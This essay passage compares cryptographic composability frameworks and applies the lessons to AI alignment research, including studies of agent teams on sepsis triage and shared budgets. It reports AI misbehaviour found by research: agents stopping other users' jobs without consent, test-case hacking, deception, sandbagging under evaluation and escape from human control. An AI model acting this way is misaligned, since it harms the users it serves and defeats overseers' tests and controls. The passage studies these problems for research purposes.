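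Familiarity better explains UC's lead. Even Hofheinz and Shoup, in their paper on its faults, wrote that a UC proof had become "a standard litmus test" for complex protocols. Künnemann and colleagues call UC the "gold standard". *Universally Composable Server Supported Signatures for Smartphones*, a paper on the electronic signature system Smart-ID, requires a framework for protocols that run concurrently and gives UC as an example. GNUC, the IITM model and constructive cryptography would also meet that requirement.

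Chevalier helped prove that UC results carry over to the IITM model, but when she and Sageloli criticized UC in 2025, they repaired it instead of switching to IITM. Farshim and colleagues also chose to rebuild UC in 2026.

Researchers sometimes choose a less familiar framework. Kremer, Künnemann and Steel used GNUC in *Universally Composable Key-Management* (2013) for the first composable specification of a key-management system. Six years later, Künnemann and his co-authors linked secure compilation to Canetti's original model, although they listed GNUC among the alternatives. They give no reason, but a paper that introduces one field to another presumably reaches more readers if it uses the model most of them know.

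The work needed to move proofs between frameworks keeps each group using its own. Even the 2022 embedding, which covers one pair of frameworks and mostly one direction, needed ten appendices. Similar difficulties led to GNUC. Hofheinz and Shoup considered repairing UC, but they expected the result to be even more complex and feared that such large changes would introduce inconsistencies, so they designed a new framework.

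If this effort were the main obstacle to switching, the embedding should have drawn UC users to the IITM model. The Stuttgart group's publication list shows little sign of that, though a group's own list is unlikely to include work by outsiders. The embedding may have reduced the pressure to switch, since a designer can now stay in UC and move a result only when necessary. The equivalence between SUC and UC has the same effect.

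The rival frameworks survive because there is no decisive test between them. A counterexample can refute a theorem, as happened to UC's composition theorem, but a definition fails only if it accepts something plainly insecure or rejects something plainly secure. The early definition of quantum key agreement, for example, accepted keys that became unsafe in use, and researchers replaced it. A rule that lets attackers reveal their code to the environment would reject even the one-time pad.

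The remaining disagreements concern cases where people have no firm intuition. UC rejects the time-lock protocols and the IITM model accepts them, but nobody would run these protocols, so no real attack could show which model is right. Hofheinz and Shoup say their objections to UC do not undermine the proof of any existing protocol, so a UC user can accept all of them and still have no practical reason to switch frameworks.

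*iUC* describes the existing models as often "a burden rather than a help" and attributes underspecified protocols and incorrect proofs to them. Usability is easier to test than a definition. For example, one could give designers the same protocol in two frameworks and count the errors in their proofs.

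## What the record suggests for AI alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, though LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, finds this usual description ambiguous. Researchers often call the field *preparadigmatic*, a term that goes back to Thomas Kuhn's history of science. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, explains in *Pre-paradigmatic* that the label fits because alignment researchers agree on a cluster of problems but share no general set of concepts, theories and methods for solving them.

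If that is right, alignment resembles cryptography before 1982. Rogaway (2004) recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that cryptographers then invented schemes and trusted the ones that clever people failed to break. Goldwasser and Micali changed this in 1982 by defining message privacy rigorously and proving that an encryption scheme had it.

The label fits the field's definitions better than its methods. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes how the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned philosophical worries into an agenda of five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. LaCroix lists methods that many researchers now use, including training on human feedback and tools for examining what happens inside a model. In *Alignment is not solved*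 (January 2026), the alignment researcher Jan Leike writes that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", which would be an odd thing to say of a field with no working methods.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

Developers mostly train and evaluate models for alignment in conversations between one agent and one user, but they increasingly deploy agents in groups. Alignment researchers therefore face their own composition question, which is whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team.

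In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

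No program can do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis, so the program has to treat at least 27. Even if it treats nobody else, the average cost is (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. The agents have to decide which goal to sacrifice.

The experiment compared a single agent doing all the work with a team in which a project manager divided it among eight coders, all nine running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that balances page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

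Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The coders kept to their own modules. Often nobody ran the finished program on patient data, and coders who noticed missed cases were less likely to fix them than an agent working alone. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was about 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference fell to about 4 points once the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to repair it. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

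Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

Agents that serve different people have further difficulties. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, one agent that acts for all users, with teams in which each user has their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings and models from three companies. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI usage that is too small for all their jobs. The coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. Teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% and 12%, and teams without messaging achieved 7% and 2%.

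Sonnet 5's agents also did less in larger teams, with 66% taking some action during the night in teams of four and only 10% in teams of sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run.

In another setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic and somebody has to move routine appointments to fit them in. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 56.9% of cases and the coordinator in 92.6%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the teams succeeded in 92.8% and the coordinator in 96.8%. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day booking, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5's teams across all clinic scenarios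 rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

Both studies make nearly the same comparison as composable security. The team corresponds to the real system, and the single agent, which sees everything and acts for everyone, corresponds to the trusted party. But the single agent is only a convenient reference, since the coordinator wasted a good part of the budget and well-instructed teams beat it at the clinic. Averaging over chosen scenarios is also a much weaker test than requiring indistinguishability to every efficient environment. Testing Mythos Preview only on the news task, for example, would have suggested that its teams were almost as safe as the model alone.

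### From test scores to guarantees

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that ordinary machine learning rewards good average performance, whereas safety research has to ensure that certain outcomes never happen. It therefore calls for replacing the performance plot with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every step.

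A more ambitious proposal is *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The specification corresponds to an ideal functionality in UC. The world model has no counterpart there, because a UC proof covers every efficient environment and so doesn't depend on describing the right one. A guarantee about an AI system that acts in hospitals or markets would depend heavily on the accuracy of the world model.

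A composable security proof can be read as a small safety case, with an explicit claim, permitted attackers, trusted setup and unproved assumptions. Graf and colleagues, for instance, could weaken the ISO proof's assumption about the certificate authority because it was written in the specification.

Rogaway would probably encourage alignment researchers to start with definitions even if proofs are far off. He thinks definitions are worthwhile without any theorems because they let people know what they are talking about. He was not writing about alignment, but in 2004 he guessed that definitions could do for other areas of computer science what they had done for cryptography, and he admitted that he had no particular evidence for this.

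### Did rivalry do any harm?

Cryptographers never settled on one framework, and their history can be read as a success or as a waste. In the favourable reading, the comparison between a real and an ideal system provided nearly all the value, and the choice of machine model was a detail. Rogaway expects the core idea of a good definition to survive many such variations. He adds that first attempts usually contain poor choices or outright errors, which do little to reduce a good definition's value. UC fits this description, since its composition theorem contained errors but nobody knows of a protocol in use that failed because of them.

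The unfavourable reading of this record starts with wasted work. For more than twenty years after RSIM and UC, nobody had a general way to carry proofs from one framework to another. The fault in how UC named its machines remained from December 2005 until 2011. A framework's machinery can also shape the research done with it. Rogaway's example is the early habit of defining security *asymptotically*, by what happens as the security parameter grows. This treats all polynomials as equally good, so cryptographers paid little attention to efficiency, and practitioners stopped reading their work. When Bellare and Rogaway promoted explicit numerical bounds instead, theorists began to ask new questions, such as which of two proofs gives the tighter guarantee.

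The evidence supports the favourable version on security and the unfavourable one on labour, but it does not show that rivalry hid the errors. Küsters, Hofheinz and Shoup, and Rausch and colleagues all found faults in UC while building or extending something else. The faults lasted because few people compared the frameworks in detail. Rogaway also thinks a field does better when rival models compete at the same conferences and people study how they relate. He thinks cryptography suffered when researchers who modelled encryption by the rules of Dolev and Yao split off into a separate community.

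### Practices worth copying

Anyone can check the 2011 counterexample to UC by hand, and every later version of UC either blocks it or does not. Alignment researchers more often report failure rates, which change with each new model. The sepsis task is closer to a counterexample because its code is public and it refutes the assumption that copies of a well-behaved model form a well-behaved team. Developers who believe they have removed the problem can rerun the task, and if they do, publishing such tests will have proved useful.

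Precise definitions make such counterexamples easier to find. Around 2001 the US National Security Agency proposed a fast method for encrypting and authenticating a message at the same time. Rogaway broke it in less than a day. He says he is not skilled at attacks and credits his success to knowing the definition the method was supposed to meet.

Translating between frameworks also exposes errors, as Rausch and colleagues found when they embedded UC in the IITM model. The two studies of agent teams would be a manageable place to try this. Srinivasan and colleagues score how a team resolves a conflict between safety and cost, while Paliskara and colleagues score how much a group of users gets done. Both tried a team lead. In the sepsis task, the lead was part of the most reliable remedy. With the shared budget, a lead helped at every team size, and a lead told to rank jobs by value beat the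 coordinator except in the largest teams. But when agents had to merge code before a deadline, clear instructions worked about as well without a lead. Testing each study's teams with the other's measure would show whether the two studies found the same benefit from a lead or different ones.

It also helps to separate a definition from the machinery used to state it. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, Rogaway (2012) gives an example from his own education. A hash function shortens a string of any length to, say, 160 bits, and cryptographers want it to be infeasible to find a *collision*, two strings with the same hash. There are more 161-bit strings than 160-bit hashes, so two of those strings must collide. A two-line program that prints them therefore exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. This means the obvious definition, "no efficient program outputs a collision", fails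 for every hash function.

Theorists concluded that they had to define hash functions as large families from which users pick a member at random, although common hash functions such as SHA-1 are not families. As a student, Rogaway thought this conclusion was beyond dispute. But the requirement came from the type of theorem people were used to proving, and in 2006 he pointed out that wording the theorems differently was enough. A theorem can give an explicit procedure that turns any attack on a protocol into a collision, so an attacker who breaks the protocol also reveals two inputs with the same hash that nobody knew before.

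Alignment experiments also depend on many details of this kind. The sepsis result depends on the number of coders, the prices and the choice of a single agent as the standard. Researchers could state the property separately, for example that a team must catch at least as many cases as one agent with the same instructions. Others could then change the remaining details to see if the result holds. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, similarly recommend that researchers distinguish alignment as an ideal from the proxies they measure.

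### When the ideal system is wrong

None of these practices would catch a fault in the ideal functionality. *Are ideal functionalities really ideal?* (Arapinis, Cortier and colleagues, 2025) presents four attacks on published functionalities for electronic voting, secure multiparty computation, anonymous lotteries and smart electricity metering. In each case the trusted party, which is supposed to define security, lacks a property people would expect. A protocol can realize such a functionality perfectly and still be open to the attack, and under the composition theorem every larger system built on the protocol inherits the weakness. Changing frameworks does not help, because they all take the functionality as given.

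Suppose an ideal voting functionality counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and gives the attacker the running total on request. The designer may have allowed this because the real protocol displays a running total. An attacker who requests the total just before and just after Alice votes learns her vote.

Arapinis and colleagues propose treating the functionality as a protocol and proving its properties with *games*. In a game for vote secrecy, a referee might toss a coin that the attacker has to guess. On heads, Alice votes yes and then Bob votes no. On tails, each casts the opposite vote. The final total is 1 in both cases, so with a sound functionality the attacker guesses correctly with probability 1/2. If the functionality reveals the running total, the attacker can ask for it after Alice's vote and always guess correctly. If a functionality passes a game, every protocol that realizes it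 passes too, since an environment could otherwise play the game and tell the two apart. Arapinis and colleagues repaired the four functionalities and proved the expected properties with Squirrel, a proof assistant for security protocols.

Others had anticipated the difficulty. Garay, Kiayias and Zhou, in *Sound and Fine-grain Specification of Ideal Functionalities*, treated writing sound functionalities as a problem in its own right. In 2004 Rogaway doubted that an ideal protocol could express everything that matters in a particular area. His example was *receipt-freeness*, which means voters cannot prove to anyone how they voted and so cannot sell their votes.

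The remedy partly brings back the practice of defining security by listing properties, which ideal functionalities had replaced. *Composability in quantum cryptography* (2010) recounts why cryptographers grew uneasy with such lists. Privacy and correctness, for instance, do not guarantee that parties choose their inputs independently, and researchers came to suspect that they might never know whether a list was complete. A set of games is such a list. Neither a list nor an ideal functionality guarantees that nothing is missing, but a mistake is less likely to survive if people describe the goal in both ways and prove that the descriptions agree.

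Alignment researchers could adopt this check today wherever they write down what a system should do. Srinivasan and colleagues found that a written safety specification alone improved the teams' results only modestly on the sepsis task and did not lead more agents to test the program. A separate list of questions about the specification, such as whether it identifies who must run the finished program, might have revealed the gap.

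### Where the comparison breaks down

Cryptographers disagreed about machines and running time, but they mostly agreed about what a secure channel or a fair auction should do. Alignment researchers disagree about the goal. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals:

- *task reliability*, where an AI system does what its users and developers want
- *social judiciousness*, where its use does not create or worsen harmful trends in society
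- *takeover avoidance*, where it does not pursue undesirable ends of its own

Some argue that progress on one alignment problem can be a setback for another. Reducing a model's factual errors makes it more reliable and spreads less misinformation. But it also makes a system that intends to escape human control more capable, so people who worry about takeover may oppose such work unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Translating a proof from UC to the IITM model is hard, but a secure channel serves the same purpose in both frameworks. Translation can't reconcile alignment groups that disagree about whether a result is progress or harm.

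In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that human values are not stable or identifiable enough to define alignment, and that even a guarantee about each AI system would not be enough, because major harms are likely to arise from interactions among many people and machines. The second point is more an objection to analyzing AI systems individually than to composition. UC's environment represents the rest of the system, and a designer can specify a whole auction with all its bidders. But Großmann's argument does imply that component guarantees will not add up to a good society without a specification of the whole.

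Trained models also lack the short programs on which cryptographic proofs rely. A proof for the one-time pad follows a program that XORs two strings. A large language model consists of billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a brief description of what they compute. The composition theorem does not depend on a component's internals, but it requires a proof that the component emulates its ideal version, and that proof does depend on them.

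The frameworks already cover programs whose code nobody knows, namely the attacker and the parties he has corrupted. For some goals, one could therefore treat an AI model as a corrupted party and prove what the ordinary software around it enforces, for instance that no payment above a limit goes through without a person's approval. Paliskara and colleagues tested a simple safeguard of this type, a check in the platform that makes an agent read its peers' messages before it commits to an action. Such safeguards can block certain actions, but they cannot ensure that an agent's medical advice is sound.

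For everything else, people find failures by testing. Leike's essay lists several that evaluations found in early reasoning models, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's hacking of test cases and the high rates of deception in OpenAI's o1. A test covers only the situations that somebody thought to set up, and Canetti made the same complaint in 2001 about security definitions written for particular settings. Models may also behave differently under test. Jha and colleagues mention *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation. Similarly, a cryptographic protocol can behave well only when it faces the dummy adversary, but a rule hiding the attacker's code from the protocol is enough to exclude this. Evaluators can't impose such a rule on a trained model and can only try to make their tests hard to recognize.

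The differences are smallest for narrow goals. Rogaway advises theorists to look for practices that have no theory yet, because practitioners rarely work on pointless problems. Engineers had combined encryption with authentication for decades before anyone defined, around 2000, what the combination should achieve. Until then people assumed that doing both was enough, although some ways of combining them are insecure. Companies now combine agents in much the same way. Defining what a team of agents must do for each of its users when those users share a budget or a calendar would not require agreement on human values. The coordinator in *Worse Together* is a rough first draft of the ideal.
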